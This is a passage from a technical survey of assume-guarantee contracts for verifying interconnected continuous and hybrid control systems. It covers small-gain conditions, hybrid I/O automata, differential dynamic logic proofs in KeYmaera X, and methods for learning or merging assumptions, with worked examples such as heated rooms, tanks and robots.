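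A more robust method leaves some slack between contracts. If a component's output is continuous and starts within the guarantee, weak satisfaction of a contract implies strong satisfaction of the same contract with a slightly wider guarantee, because the output needs time to cross the extra margin. The circular argument is therefore valid if the widened guarantee still fits the neighbour's assumption. Saoud and colleagues illustrate this with a component $x' = \sqrt{w} - x$ that starts at zero and takes its own state as the input $w$. If $w$ stays between 0 and $a^2$, then $x$ stays between 0 and $a$. For $a = 2$, the guarantee is $x \le 2$ and the assumption is $w \le 4$, which leaves enough slack. The same argument works for every $a$ above 1, so $x$ never exceeds 1. No smaller bound holds, because one solution, $(1 - e^{-t/2})^2$, approaches 1. The contract also covers the solution that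 stays at zero.

*Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) gives a related condition. A component strongly satisfies a contract that keeps it in a closed set if its equations are locally Lipschitz (a smoothness condition) and it stays in the set even under small extra disturbances.

### Equations that make loops safe

A function is Lipschitz if a change in its input changes its output by at most a constant $L$ times as much. The square root violates this near zero, where its slope grows without limit. To see why that matters, replace $\sqrt{|x|}$ with $L|x|$ in the loop, and let $m$ be the largest size that either variable reaches up to time $t$. No variable changes faster than $Lm$, so

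$$m \le L\,t\,m.$$

For $t$ below $1/L$, this is possible only if $m = 0$. Both variables therefore stay at zero until $1/L$, and we can repeat the argument from there. The Lipschitz constant provides the fixed time step required for the induction. For the square root, the same reasoning gives only $m \le t\sqrt{m}$, which allows any $m$ up to $t^2$.

Saoud and colleagues prove a general version, in which weak satisfaction is enough for any network, with or without loops, if the equations are Lipschitz and the contracts' conditions are that certain signals always stay in certain sets. Weak satisfaction can be checked at the boundary of a component's set, where the state must not move outwards under any input that meets the assumption. Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023) build on this theorem in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*. They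 prove each local contract with a barrier function, a function of the component's state that starts non-negative and stays non-negative as the state evolves. In discrete time, *Invariant Sets for Assume-Guarantee Contracts* similarly reduces checking a contract to finding an invariant set, a set that the system cannot leave.

Most physical models of heat, motion and electricity are Lipschitz as long as their variables stay bounded. Dry friction and ideal switches are common exceptions.

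Neither strong satisfaction nor Lipschitz equations help with a property such as "eventually sends a reply". Suppose each of two machines eventually sends a message if it receives one. Both contracts hold even if both machines stay silent forever. There is no moment at which the property first fails, so induction over time cannot rule this out.

### When components also jump

The output of a hybrid component can change instantly, which breaks the continuity that the arguments above rely on. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, extend the theory by measuring time as a pair $(t, j)$, where $t$ is the elapsed time and $j$ is the number of jumps so far. Strong satisfaction now requires the guarantee to last for some further time $\delta$ if the component keeps flowing, and to hold just after the jump as well if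 it jumps.

The components have to share one such clock, although they jump at different times. If one component jumps once at time 1 and twice at time 1.5, and another jumps once at time 0.5, the shared clock counts four jumps, and each component's state stays the same during the other's jumps.

The main results carry over. Weak satisfaction is enough for chains, and strong satisfaction with a closed guarantee is enough when a component's output feeds back into its input. Two components in a loop reduce to this second case if we first join them as a chain. Slack also works, but it must exceed the largest jump of the output. If the output can jump by 5 degrees, the guarantee may have to be widened by more than 5 degrees and still fit within the neighbour's assumption, which may not be possible.

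Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud's numerical example of this result contains a mistake, although the result holds. The component flows with $x' = \sqrt{w} - x$ while $x$ is below 0.9 and then jumps to $0.1w$. The contract assumes $w \le a^2$ and guarantees $x \le a$, where $a \ge 11$. With $a = 11$ and a constant input of 121, the component jumps to 12.1, violating the guarantee. The example works with $a = 3$.

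In another version, for Lipschitz equations, the engineer has to find a closed set that contains the initial states and that no flow or jump can leave under any input the assumption allows. This gives weak satisfaction, which is then enough to make feedback safe without slack. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves tools for checking such contracts to future work. Hybrid automata whose guards depend on signals from other components need further proof rules.

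### A linear loop

Linear equations are Lipschitz, so circular reasoning about them is sound. But it may still fail to prove anything. Consider two components that start at zero and receive disturbances $|w_1| \le 1$ and $|w_2| \le 1$:

$$x_1' = -x_1 + a\,x_2 + w_1, \qquad x_2' = -x_2 + b\,x_1 + w_2.$$

If $|x_2|$ never exceeds $r_2$, then $|x_1|$ never exceeds $|a|r_2 + 1$, because above that level the term $-x_1$ outweighs everything that could push $x_1$ outwards. The same holds the other way round, so the smallest bounds that close the loop satisfy

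$$r_1 = |a|\,r_2 + 1, \qquad r_2 = |b|\,r_1 + 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r_1 = \frac{1+|a|}{1-|ab|}.$$

A positive solution exists only if $|ab| < 1$. This is the small-gain condition, which requires the product of the amplifications around a feedback loop to be less than one. The condition $g\gamma < 1$ in the previous section's bound for partly nonlinear systems has the same form. Saoud and colleagues show that several versions of the small-gain theorem, which control engineers have long used to prove stability, are special cases of reasoning with contracts.

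Checking each loop separately is not enough in larger networks. Suppose each of three components receives 0.6 times the state of each of the other two. The product around every loop is 0.36 or less, but each component receives two influences, so the bounds would have to satisfy $r = 1.2r + 1$, which has no positive solution. If all the couplings are positive, the system is unstable. The general condition for contracts of this kind is that every eigenvalue of the matrix of amplifications has absolute value less than 1.

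The algebra also requires finite bounds, since $r_1 = \infty$ satisfies $r_1 = |ab|r_1 + |a| + 1$ too. In a linear system, the states are finite at every finite time, so the induction can start. Nonlinear loops can reach infinity in finite time. Saoud and colleagues give the component $x' = w$ with output $y = x^2$ and starting state 1. With a bounded input, its state is finite at every finite time, but if we feed its output back into its input, the state is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at time 1. Their definitions therefore include trajectories that end. If a proof considered only trajectories that last forever, this loop would have none, and any statement about it would count as proved.

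### What the bounds leave out

With $a = b = 0.9$, both bounds are $1.9/0.19 = 10$. No smaller bound would be correct, because if both disturbances stay at 1, both variables follow $10(1 - e^{-0.1t})$, which approaches 10 and passes 9 after about 23 time units.

Now change the sign of $b$, so that $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.9$. The contract bounds contain only $|a|$ and $|b|$, so they are still 10. But the second component now pushes back. When $x_1$ is positive, it drives $x_2$ down, and a negative $x_2$ drives $x_1$ down in turn. The largest value that $x_1$ can reach is

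$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\big(|\cos 0.9t| + |\sin 0.9t|\big)\,dt \approx 1.26,$$

so the contract bound is about eight times too large. With $a = 1.1$ and $b = -1.1$, the small-gain condition fails and no contract with fixed bounds exists. Asymmetric ranges do not help, because the width of each range would have to be at least 1.1 times the width of the other plus 2. Yet the system is stable, and the true bound hardly changes, from 1.260 to 1.264.

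The contracts cannot establish a fixed bound on the state here, because they contain only the sizes of the signals and so also describe the system with $a = b = 1.1$, whose state can grow without limit. Bounds that grow with time do exist, but they rise as $10(e^{0.1t} - 1)$ and reach about 17 after ten time units.

The interface is the set of signals through which components influence one another, and a contract preserves only what it states about those signals. If the contracts describe an exchange of energy instead of a range, the sign survives. Multiplying each equation by its own variable gives

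$$\tfrac12 (x_1^2)' = -x_1^2 + a\,x_1x_2 + x_1w_1, \qquad \tfrac12 (x_2^2)' = -x_2^2 + b\,x_1x_2 + x_2w_2.$$

Each component satisfies its own balance whatever the other one does, so the reasoning is not circular. If $b = -a$, the $x_1x_2$ terms cancel when we add the two balances, and the length of $(x_1, x_2)$ cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, however strong the coupling is. Control engineers call components with such balances dissipative.

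| $a$ | $b$ | Bound on $x_1$ from ranges | Bound on $x_1$ from energy | Largest possible $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 14.1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 10 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 1.1 | −1.1 | none | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | none | none | unlimited |

The energy contracts are much better when the signs differ and somewhat worse when they agree, because they bound the combined length of the two variables, not each one separately. The best interface therefore depends on the system, and someone has to choose one before the proof starts.

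Chaining contracts can also lose information. Suppose two thermometers measure the same room and an alarm sounds if their readings differ by more than 1 degree. If each thermometer's contract guarantees only a reading between 18 and 22 degrees, the alarm's contract has to allow a difference of up to 4 degrees, although accurate thermometers would never differ. To avoid this, the guarantees would have to state that both readings stay close to the same temperature.

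A guarantee can be more informative if it describes how signals change. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink, 2021) uses linear dynamics instead of fixed ranges as assumptions and guarantees. In the loop above, such a guarantee could specify how $x_2$ responds to $x_1$, including the sign. At the extreme, a guarantee that repeats the component's full equations loses no information, but checking the neighbour against it is as hard as checking the whole system.

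Another option is to merge components that interact strongly and keep contracts only between the groups. Kanno and colleagues treat this grouping as a design choice. Smaller groups take less computation to analyse, but the analysis of each group must treat more of its surroundings as an unknown disturbance. For the loop with couplings of 1.1 and −1.1, the proof succeeds if we merge the two components and analyse their two variables together.

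## How are hybrid components that exchange continuous signals verified separately?

Two programs that exchange messages influence each other only when a message arrives, so a contract between them can be a rule about messages. Two rooms that share a wall exchange heat continuously, so a contract between them has to describe whole temperature curves, each of which depends on the other at every moment. Automata researchers let components share variables continuously, then relax how closely the shared values must agree so that a tool can compute with them. Researchers who use theorem provers let each component read the others' signals only at measurement times and bound how much a signal can change between measurements.

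### Automata that share variables

The standard model in the automata-based approach is the hybrid input/output automaton (Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager, 2003), a hybrid automaton whose variables and jumps are each classified as input, output or internal. An automaton controls its outputs and internal variables but must accept any input. When two automata run in parallel, one automaton's output is the other's input at every instant, and shared jumps happen at the same time.

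Automaton $P$ implements automaton $Q$ if $Q$ can produce every external record that $P$ can produce. An external record contains the input and output signals over time and the visible jumps. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2017) note in *Change and Delay Contracts for Hybrid System Component Verification* that if $P$ implements $Q$, anything proved about $Q$ also holds for $P$, and that the relation is preserved under composition, so $P$ running with a third component implements $Q$ running with that component.

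Comparing all records directly is impractical, so tools search for a simulation relation. This is like the approximate simulation that links reduced and full models, except that it allows no error and must match jumps as well as continuous motion. If such a relation pairs every initial state of $P$ with an initial state of $Q$, then $P$ implements $Q$, written $P \preceq Q$.

### Proof rules for two automata

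Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the real components and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ simpler automata that stand in for them. The non-circular rule is

$$\frac{P_1 \preceq Q_1 \qquad\quad Q_1 \parallel P_2 \preceq Q_2}{P_1 \parallel P_2 \;\preceq\; Q_1 \parallel Q_2}$$

It needs $P_1$ to behave like $Q_1$ in any surroundings. Two heated rooms show why that is often too much to ask. Give each room the thermostat and weather from the first example of this report, and let heat also leak through the shared wall at 0.05 times the temperature difference. The claim to prove is that both rooms stay between 18 and 22 degrees. Room 1 cannot promise this alone, because a neighbour at 100 degrees would overheat it. The circular rule lets each room rely on the other's stand-in:

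$$\frac{P_1 \parallel Q_2 \preceq Q_1 \qquad\quad Q_1 \parallel P_2 \preceq Q_2}{P_1 \parallel P_2 \;\preceq\; Q_1 \parallel Q_2}$$

Let $Q_1$ be an automaton whose temperature can vary freely between 18 and 22 degrees at no more than 1.9 degrees an hour, and define $Q_2$ likewise. If room 2 stays in its range, room 1 warms at 0.1 to 1.9 degrees an hour with the heater on and cools at 0.1 to 1.9 degrees an hour with it off. The heater must be off above 22 degrees and on below 18, so room 1 also stays in its range, and both premises hold.

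The circular rule is not sound as it stands. Suppose $P_1$ and $P_2$ can both take a shared step that opens a vent, but their stand-ins $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ cannot. A shared step occurs only when both components take it, so the vent never opens when $P_1$ runs with $Q_2$ or when $P_2$ runs with $Q_1$. Both premises hold, but the real components can open the vent together.

The rule becomes sound if we also require that, whenever $P_1$ and $P_2$ can take a joint step, at least one of the stand-ins can take it from its matching state. Suppose $Q_2$ can. By the first premise, $Q_1$ can then follow. Since $Q_1$ can take the step, $Q_2$ stays matched to $P_2$ by the second premise. This argument assumes that a stand-in has only one way to follow a given step. The rooms meet the condition. While both temperatures are in range, a room at 22 degrees is cooling or must switch to cooling, and a room at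 18 is warming or must switch to warming, so no joint step takes both rooms out of range.

### Agreeing only at the ends of a step

Even with a sound rule, a tool would have to check that two components agree on a signal at every instant. In *Assume-guarantee reasoning for hybrid I/O-automata by over-approximation of continuous interaction*, Frehse, Han and Krogh (2004) check each component in the context of the other. According to Müller and colleagues, the method replaces each component's automaton with a timed transition system that approximates it. A timed transition represents a stretch of continuous behaviour as one step, with a duration and a state at each end. The two components then need to agree only on the duration and the shared values at both ends, not on the curve in between. Every real joint behaviour meets this weaker condition, so the result is an over-approximation and a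 proof of safety remains sound.

If the components' models have to agree on a shared signal only at the ends of each time step, the loss of precision depends on the dynamics. Suppose one component integrates a signal, $x' = u$, and its model constrains $u$ only by $|u| \le 10$. The other component produces $u$ and can change it by at most 1 unit per second. If $u$ is zero at both ends of a one-second step, the real $x$ can change by at most 0.25, because $u$ can rise to 0.5 and must then come back. With agreement only at the ends, the analysis allows $x$ to change by almost 10. Shorter steps do not help, because $u$ could still be anywhere up to 10 inside each of them. Adding the limit on the rate of $u$ to the integrator's model restores the bound of 0.25.

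For linear hybrid automata, comparing components only at the start and end of each step loses nothing. In each mode of such an automaton, the rates of change must lie in a fixed convex set that does not depend on the state. Despite the name, these are not systems with linear differential equations. If a variable can get from one value to another in a given time, it can also do so along a straight line. Two components that agree on the values at the start and end of a step can therefore follow the same straight lines, so some real joint behaviour has those values. Frehse, Han and Krogh's implementation handles only this class, according to Müller and colleagues.

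Most physical systems are not linear hybrid automata, so they have to be approximated first. If the wall in the room example leaks twice as much, a room with its heater off can change at any rate from −2.1 to +0.1 degrees an hour, depending on its temperature and its neighbour's. A linear hybrid automaton with that fixed range would let the room warm past 22 degrees with the heater off, and the proof would fail. In reality, the room warms without heating only when it is cold and its neighbour is hot, and at 22 degrees it always cools by at least 0.7 degrees an hour. Splitting each mode at 20 degrees fixes the problem, because the highest rate in the upper half is then −0.3, but it doubles the number of modes for each room.

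Müller and colleagues describe a similar rule by Henzinger, Minea and Prabhu (2001) for hierarchical hybrid systems, in which components contain other components. Its approximation drops the continuous behaviour of individual components altogether, so the rule works only for properties that do not depend on that behaviour. Müller and colleagues, who propose a rival method, say such properties are rare in physical systems. The rule could not show, for example, that the rooms stay below 22 degrees.

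Benvenuti and co-authors later developed a contract framework for hybrid automata. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud criticise it for describing solutions by elapsed time alone, whereas their own theory also counts jumps.

### Components as logical formulas

The theorem-proving approach uses differential dynamic logic to write each component as a program and its contract as a formula about that program. In these programs, $x := \theta$ assigns a value, $x := *$ assigns an arbitrary one, and $?H$ ends the run if the condition $H$ is false. A differential equation such as $\{x' = \theta \,\&\, H\}$ runs for any length of time while $H$ holds. Programs can run in sequence ($\alpha;\beta$), be alternatives ($\alpha \cup \beta$) or repeat any number of times ($\alpha^*$). The formula $[\alpha]\phi$ means that $\phi$ holds after every possible run of $\alpha$. Proving a formula about a repeated program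 requires a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each repetition preserves.

In *A Component-based Approach to Hybrid Systems Safety Verification*, Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016) write the contract of a component as

$$\phi \;\rightarrow\; \big[(\textit{in};\ \textit{ctrl};\ \textit{plant})^*\big]\,(\textit{safe} \wedge \textit{out}).$$

Here $\phi$ describes the initial states, *ctrl* is the controller and *plant* the differential equations. The part *in*, for example $v := *;\ ?\,0 \le v \le V$, gives each input an arbitrary value that satisfies the contract's assumption, so the proof covers every neighbouring component that respects the assumption.

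Their example is a car's cruise control. A controller reads the car's speed $v$ and picks a target speed $v_{tr}$ between 0 and $V$. An actuator reads the target, sets the acceleration to $(v_{tr} - v)/\varepsilon$, and keeps it for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds. After $s$ seconds, the speed is $v + (s/\varepsilon)(v_{tr} - v)$, which lies between the old speed and the target, so it also stays between 0 and $V$. Each component's input is the other's output, but each reads only values established in earlier steps. This avoids circular reasoning, as sampling does for contracts in continuous time.

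The composition theorem requires a proof of each contract and a check that, at each connection, the output's guarantee implies the input's assumption. It then establishes that the whole system is safe, without another proof about its dynamics. This result holds for every order in which the controllers might act at the same instant. Ten controllers have more than 3.6 million such orders, and a direct proof would have to list them all or assume a single one.

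Müller and colleagues (2016) exclude "physical entanglement" between components, so robots may drive near one another but not push one another. Components may share only constants and the system clock, which means no component's differential equation can contain another component's variable. This excludes two rooms with a shared wall, since each room's equation contains the other's temperature. Each room could instead read its neighbour's temperature at measurement times and hold that value until the next measurement, but the proof would then cover heat flow calculated from the held values, not the actual temperatures. The continuous-time contracts of Saoud and colleagues do cover rooms that exchange heat continuously through a wall.

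### Change and delay contracts

Guarantees with fixed ranges are also weak when components move. If a robot's contract specifies only that a person is somewhere in the building, it can guarantee no collision only by keeping the robot in a region the person never enters. The contracts of 2017 therefore relate each value on a port to the previous one. A change contract limits the difference between two successive values, and a delay contract limits that difference as a function of the time between them. In *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018) call the delay contracts rate contracts.

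Their running example has a remote control, a robot and an obstacle on a line. The remote control sends speed advice $d$, and successive pieces of advice differ by at most $D$, which is a change contract. The obstacle moves at a speed of at most $S$, so its position satisfies the delay contract

$$|p_o - p_o^-| \;\le\; S\,(t - t^-),$$

where the minus sign marks the previous measurement. The robot measures the obstacle at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds and follows the advice only if the distance ahead exceeds $(d + S)\,\varepsilon$. Otherwise it stops. With advice of 1 metre per second, an obstacle speed of at most 1.5 and measurements every 0.2 seconds, the robot needs more than half a metre. During that time the robot covers at most 0.2 metres and the obstacle at most 0.3, so they cannot meet.

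Like the limit on the rate of $u$ for the integrator, the delay contract keeps only the part of the continuous behaviour that matters between measurements. It uses the elapsed time, $t - t^-$, rather than the maximum $\varepsilon$, because all plants in the composed system run for the same time. The component therefore reads its inputs at the end of each round, when the duration is known.

Sensors are also inexact. If each measurement can be wrong by up to $\Lambda$, two successive readings can err in opposite directions, so the robot's assumption has to allow a change of $S(t - t^-) + 2\Lambda$. The original robot then fails the compatibility check, and its controller needs a larger safety distance and a new proof, while the obstacle's proof does not change.

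Müller and colleagues describe the safety property as no collision while driving, but the formula only requires the robot's position to differ from the obstacle's when the robot's speed is positive. The model allows the remote control to send negative speeds. Suppose it sends −5 metres per second while the obstacle stands half a metre behind the robot. The distance "ahead" is then −0.5, which exceeds the threshold $(d + S)\,\varepsilon$ of −0.7, so the robot accepts the advice and hits the obstacle after a tenth of a second. The proof is still correct, because the formula does not cover driving backwards. Requiring $d \ge 0$ would exclude this case.

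### What the proofs cost

Müller and colleagues implemented the composition theorem as a tactic in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. A tactic is a program that assembles a proof from steps the prover's small core checks one by one. This tactic starts from the composed system and handles one component at a time. It reorders independent statements, drops those that cannot affect the component, and replaces each connection with an arbitrary value that meets the assumption. The result is the formula already proved for that component. Adding the theorem to the core as a new rule would have been faster to run, but the correctness of every proof would then depend on complicated code for checking the rule's side conditions.

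The method was compared with proofs of the whole system on four examples. Times are in seconds on a laptop processor, and the script columns count the proof steps a person had to supply.

| Example | Component proofs | Joining them | Total | Whole system at once | Script, in parts | Script, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 32 + 101 | 56 | 189 | 1,934 | none | none |
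| Train and radio controller | 127 + 608 | 179 | 914 | 15,306 | none | none |
| Robot and moving obstacle | 469 + 117 | 132 | 718 | 902 | 31 | 96 |
| Car following another car | 135 + 351 | 267 | 753 | 568 | 50 | 131 |

(The 2017 paper prints a total of 873 for the train, but its parts add up to 914.)

The train example uses a change contract to constrain successive orders from a radio controller. Each order tells a train to go no faster than $d$ beyond a point $m$, and must satisfy $(d^-)^2 - d^2 \le 2b(m - m^-)$, where $d^-$ and $m^-$ are the previous order's values and $b$ is the train's braking power. With $b = 0.8$ metres per second squared, lowering the limit from 50 to 30 metres per second requires moving the point at least 1,000 metres further along, the distance the train needs to slow by that much. The whole-system proof took almost 17 times as long as the proof in parts. Müller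 and colleagues attribute such savings to the controllers' choices, because a whole-system proof has to work through their combinations.

In the car example, the leading car guarantees that its speed changes no faster than it can brake or accelerate, and that it covers at least the distance its average speed implies. Proving the system in parts took a third more machine time than proving it whole, but the person writing the proof supplied fewer than half as many steps. Machine time is easy to come by here, so the shorter script probably matters more than the longer run. Müller and colleagues warn that times for scripted proofs depend heavily on the script, although one person wrote all of them in a similar style.

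Reusing proofs increases the savings. If the radio controller changes but keeps its interface, only its own proof and the joining step need repeating. These took 306 seconds, compared with 15,306 seconds for the whole system. The theorem allows any number of components, but the tested systems have only two or three, and the experiments do not measure how the joining step grows with the number of components.

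### Contracts about timing

Software that controls a physical system also has to act in time. *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (Lunel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2019) therefore attaches a time limit to each component. A controller has a reactivity $\delta$, the longest time between two consecutive runs. A plant has a controllability $\Delta$, the longest time it can evolve safely without control. Joining them is safe if $\delta \le \Delta$, both contracts hold and are compatible, and neither component changes the variables in the other's guarantee.

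In their example, water leaves a tank at a rate of 0.75 and enters at 1 while the inlet is open. The controller closes the inlet when the level reaches 6.5 and opens it when the level falls to 3.5, and the tank has to stay between 3 and 7. The controller runs at least every 0.05 seconds and the tank has a controllability of 0.2. The user also supplies a composition invariant, which links the real level to the last measured one:

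$$\textit{level} = (\textit{inflow} - \textit{outflow})\,(t - \tau) + \textit{measured level},$$

where $\tau$ is the time of the last measurement.

The controller in the printed model has two options, one for levels of at least 6.5 and one for levels of at most 3.5. Between those levels neither option is available, so the run ends. The plant cannot continue for more than 0.05 seconds without the controller, so a tank that starts at 5 has no run longer than that and is trivially safe. This is probably a slip, because the controller's contract describes what happens between the thresholds. Adding a third option that leaves the inlet unchanged fixes the model. A level that starts between 3.5 and 6.5 then stays between 3.46 and 6.52, because the tank can drain by at most 0.0375 and fill by at most 0.0125 before the controller acts.

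When controllers share a processor, their reactivities (the limits on how long each may wait between runs) add up. Two controllers with limits of 0.05 and 0.02 seconds may each wait up to 0.07 seconds on one processor, while on separate processors the combined limit is 0.05 seconds. The combined controllability of two tanks, the longest they can safely go without control, is the smaller of their individual values. In the example this is 0.15 seconds, so even the shared processor is fast enough. A controller's proof carries over only if neither its program nor its guarantee refers to its own limit, because composition changes that limit.

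To join two plants, Lunel and colleagues also require that neither plant's equations contain the other's variables. In their example, the first tank drains into the second at a rate that does not depend on the first tank's water level. Real tanks drain faster when the level is higher, so the second tank's equation would contain the first tank's level and the theorem would not apply. We would have to treat both tanks as one plant and split off only the controllers.

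### The two routes compared

Differential dynamic logic allows nonlinear equations inside a component but no continuous coupling between components. Hybrid input/output automata allow this coupling, but the implemented rule handles only fixed ranges of rates. Neither implementation could verify two nonlinear tanks with level-dependent flow as separate components without first replacing the equations with ranges, which loses precision.

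Automata tools need less human help with the proof than theorem provers do, because once someone has chosen the stand-ins $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, a program can search for a simulation relation. The search may fail because the stand-ins are too loose, as with the leakier wall, and then a person or a program has to refine them. In theorem proving, a person chooses the components and writes the interfaces. KeYmaera X found the proofs for the robot with a remote control and for the train without help, but the other two examples needed scripts, and there is no general method for finding loop invariants.

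Trusting a certificate from an automata tool requires trusting the tool's geometric computations and the approximation of the dynamics. A separate program could recheck the simulation relation without repeating the search, which would leave less code to trust. A KeYmaera X proof depends on the prover's small core and on the solver Z3, which handled the arithmetic in these experiments.

Both kinds of certificate are about a model. Müller et al. (2019) note that verified models use real numbers and leave some control choices open, while the code that runs uses floating-point numbers and makes definite choices. Their translation from model to code has to preserve correctness despite these differences, and it assumes that the C compiler is correct. The robot that may reverse into an obstacle and the tank whose clock stops are a different kind of error, which a proof checker accepts. To catch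 such errors, someone has to compare the formula with its intended meaning and check that the model has runs in which time passes.

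## Where do the assumptions come from, and does splitting save effort?

The proof rules in the last two sections start from given assumptions, which someone has to find. An assumption must be weak enough for the neighbouring component to meet and strong enough for the proof to succeed. In the earlier example of a controller that picks a speed of 1, 2 or 3, any assumed speed limit from 3 to just under 4 works. Most systems have far more signals, and the range that works may be narrow or empty.

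### The weakest assumption

For a component $H_1$ and a safety property $P$, the weakest assumption is the set of all neighbour behaviours with which $H_1$ satisfies $P$:

$$A_w = \{\, e : H_1 \parallel e \models P \,\}.$$

Every assumption that makes the proof about $H_1$ succeed is a subset of $A_w$. The whole system is therefore safe exactly when $A_w$ contains everything the real neighbour can do at the interface, so choosing $A_w$ as the assumption never makes the proof fail for a safe system.

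The drawback is that the weakest assumption can be very large. Suppose a component reads zeros and ones until a "stop" signal arrives. It silently picks any 1, counts digits starting with that 1, and fails if "stop" arrives at the count of twenty. An automaton with 22 states can do this. The weakest assumption is that "stop" never arrives when the twentieth most recent digit is a 1. A deterministic automaton that checks this has to remember the last 20 digits, which takes more than a million states. In general, the weakest assumption for a component with $n$ states can need up to about $2^n$ states.

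Continuous components have a similar problem. Suppose $x' = -x + w$ starts at zero and the property is that $|x|$ never exceeds 1. The assumption $|w| \le 1$ is sufficient, but the weakest assumption allows much more. For example, a pulse of $w = 100$ that lasts a hundredth of a time unit raises $x$ only to 0.995. Whether a second pulse is allowed depends on how far $x$ has fallen since the first, so an exact description of the weakest assumption has to track $x$.

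A proof rarely needs the weakest assumption. If the neighbour in the first example never sends a 1, the assumption "no 1s" is enough, and it can be represented with a single state. The methods below therefore look for an assumption that allows everything the neighbour does and nothing the component can't tolerate.

### Learning an assumption

For finite-state systems, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) automated the search with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown finite automaton. L* finds out whether the automaton should accept particular sequences, proposes an automaton, and corrects it when it receives a counterexample. Here the sequences consist of events at the interface, and running $H_1$ on a sequence shows whether to accept it. The search then repeats these steps:

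1. L* proposes an assumption $A$.
2. A model checker tests whether $H_1$ running with $A$ satisfies $P$. If it does not, $A$ allows a harmful sequence, and L* strengthens $A$.
3. The model checker tests whether the neighbour $H_2$ satisfies $A$. If it does, the proof is complete.
4. If it does not, the checker runs $H_1$ on the sequence that violated $A$. If $P$ fails, the system really is unsafe. Otherwise $A$ was too strong, and L* weakens it.

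Suppose a pump burns out if it starts while its valve is closed, and its controller can send "open", "close" and "start". A "start" at the beginning is harmful, so L* first proposes the assumption that the controller never sends "start". The pump is safe under that assumption, but the real controller violates it by opening the valve and then starting the pump. Running the pump on this sequence does no harm, so L* adds a state. Its second proposal allows "start" only while the valve is open, which is the weakest assumption that keeps the pump safe.

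If the smallest automaton for the weakest assumption has $n$ states, L* makes at most $n-1$ wrong proposals. It may stop much earlier, because any assumption that passes both tests is sufficient. But when the proof needs an assumption close to the weakest one, $n$ may be in the millions, and each proposal requires at least one run of the model checker.

The learning algorithm L* needs a finite list of interface events, and a temperature curve does not provide one. Bogomolov and colleagues note that earlier learning methods handled discrete transition systems but not hybrid ones.

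### Merging modes

For hybrid systems, Bogomolov and colleagues build the assumption from the controller itself by merging some of its modes. For each mode, the tool computes every rate of change that can occur within the mode's invariant. The merged mode allows the convex hull of these rates, which is the smallest convex set containing them. Its invariant is the convex hull of the original invariants, and it keeps all transitions. The merged controller allows every behaviour of the real one, so the real controller automatically satisfies the assumption, and only the proof about the plant can fail.

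Some merges lose information the proof needs. If we merge the "on" and "off" modes of the room thermostat, the hull of "at most 22 degrees" and "at least 18 degrees" contains every temperature, so the merged model no longer limits how hot or cold the room can get.

If the analysis of the plant with the merged controller reaches a bad state, the tool follows the same path in the original system, trying every original mode that the merged modes stand for. If no original path gets to the end, the alarm was false, and the tool usually splits the merged mode where the furthest path stopped, separating one original mode from the rest. Each such split adds one mode, so in the worst case the procedure recovers the original controller after a finite number of rounds. If an original path does reach the bad state, the tool reports the system as unsafe. That report can be wrong because the reachable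 sets along the path are over-approximations.

Bogomolov and colleagues implemented the method in SpaceEx and tested it on networks of three or four tanks joined by channels. A controller goes through phases, choosing among up to six channel settings in each. The models have 17 to 21 continuous variables. The flow in an open channel can lie anywhere in a fixed range, change at a constant rate, or approach a target value gradually. The table lists six of the 36 test cases, with times in seconds.

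| Tanks | Flow in the channels | Refinements | Original controller | Merged controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fixed range | 0 | 780 | 15 |
| 3 | approaches a target | 0 | 1,544 | 86 |
| 3 | constant rate | 2 | 142 | 250 |
| 3 | approaches a target | 7 | 707 | 2,159 |
| 4 | constant rate | 0 | 1,351 | 1,319 |
| 4 | approaches a target | 0 | 3,603 | 3,125 |

Merging was faster in 33 of the 36 cases, but the median speed-up was only about 1.7. In the twelve cases with four tanks and changing flow rates, the speed-up never exceeded 1.32. In the fifth row, merging reduced the number of steps in SpaceEx's search from 1,293 to 787, but each step took about 60% longer, probably because merged modes produce larger reachable sets, which take longer to process. Merging also keeps the plant's continuous variables, so it reduces branching but not the state dimension.

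In the fourth row, the search needed more than twice as many steps as the original analysis because of repeated false alarms. Bogomolov and colleagues attribute this to an unfortunate choice of which bad path to examine. For a new system, nobody knows in advance how many refinements the search will need.

### Solving for the numbers in a contract

When an engineer already knows the form of a contract, optimisation can supply its numbers. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, study contracts made of linear inequalities relating signal values at consecutive time steps. They reduce checking whether a linear system satisfies such a contract to linear programs, which are problems of finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Computers solve these quickly even when they are large.

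*Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2021) gives a method for checking whether the contracts of two components in a chain together imply a contract for the whole. It takes one linear program per inequality to be proved. In the paper's example, a car must stay at least two seconds behind the car in front. One component measures the leader's position and speed, with a delay of up to 0.1 seconds and some noise, and the other drives the car. The leader's real speed changes by at most 2.94 metres per second in one time step of 0.3 seconds. The delay can add 1.96 metres per second to the measured change, and noise adds a little more. The driving component therefore assumes that the measured speed changes by at most 5.1 metres per second per step.

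The ten linear programs for this example compute how far the worst case exceeds what the contracts allow. The largest excess was exactly zero, so the contracts fit but have no slack. We can also use the programs to find tolerances. If we set the tolerance for the measured speed to zero and solve again, the excess is the smallest tolerance that works. The engineer still has to choose which inequalities to write. The theorem covers chains, and Sharf and colleagues leave feedback loops and hybrid systems to future work.

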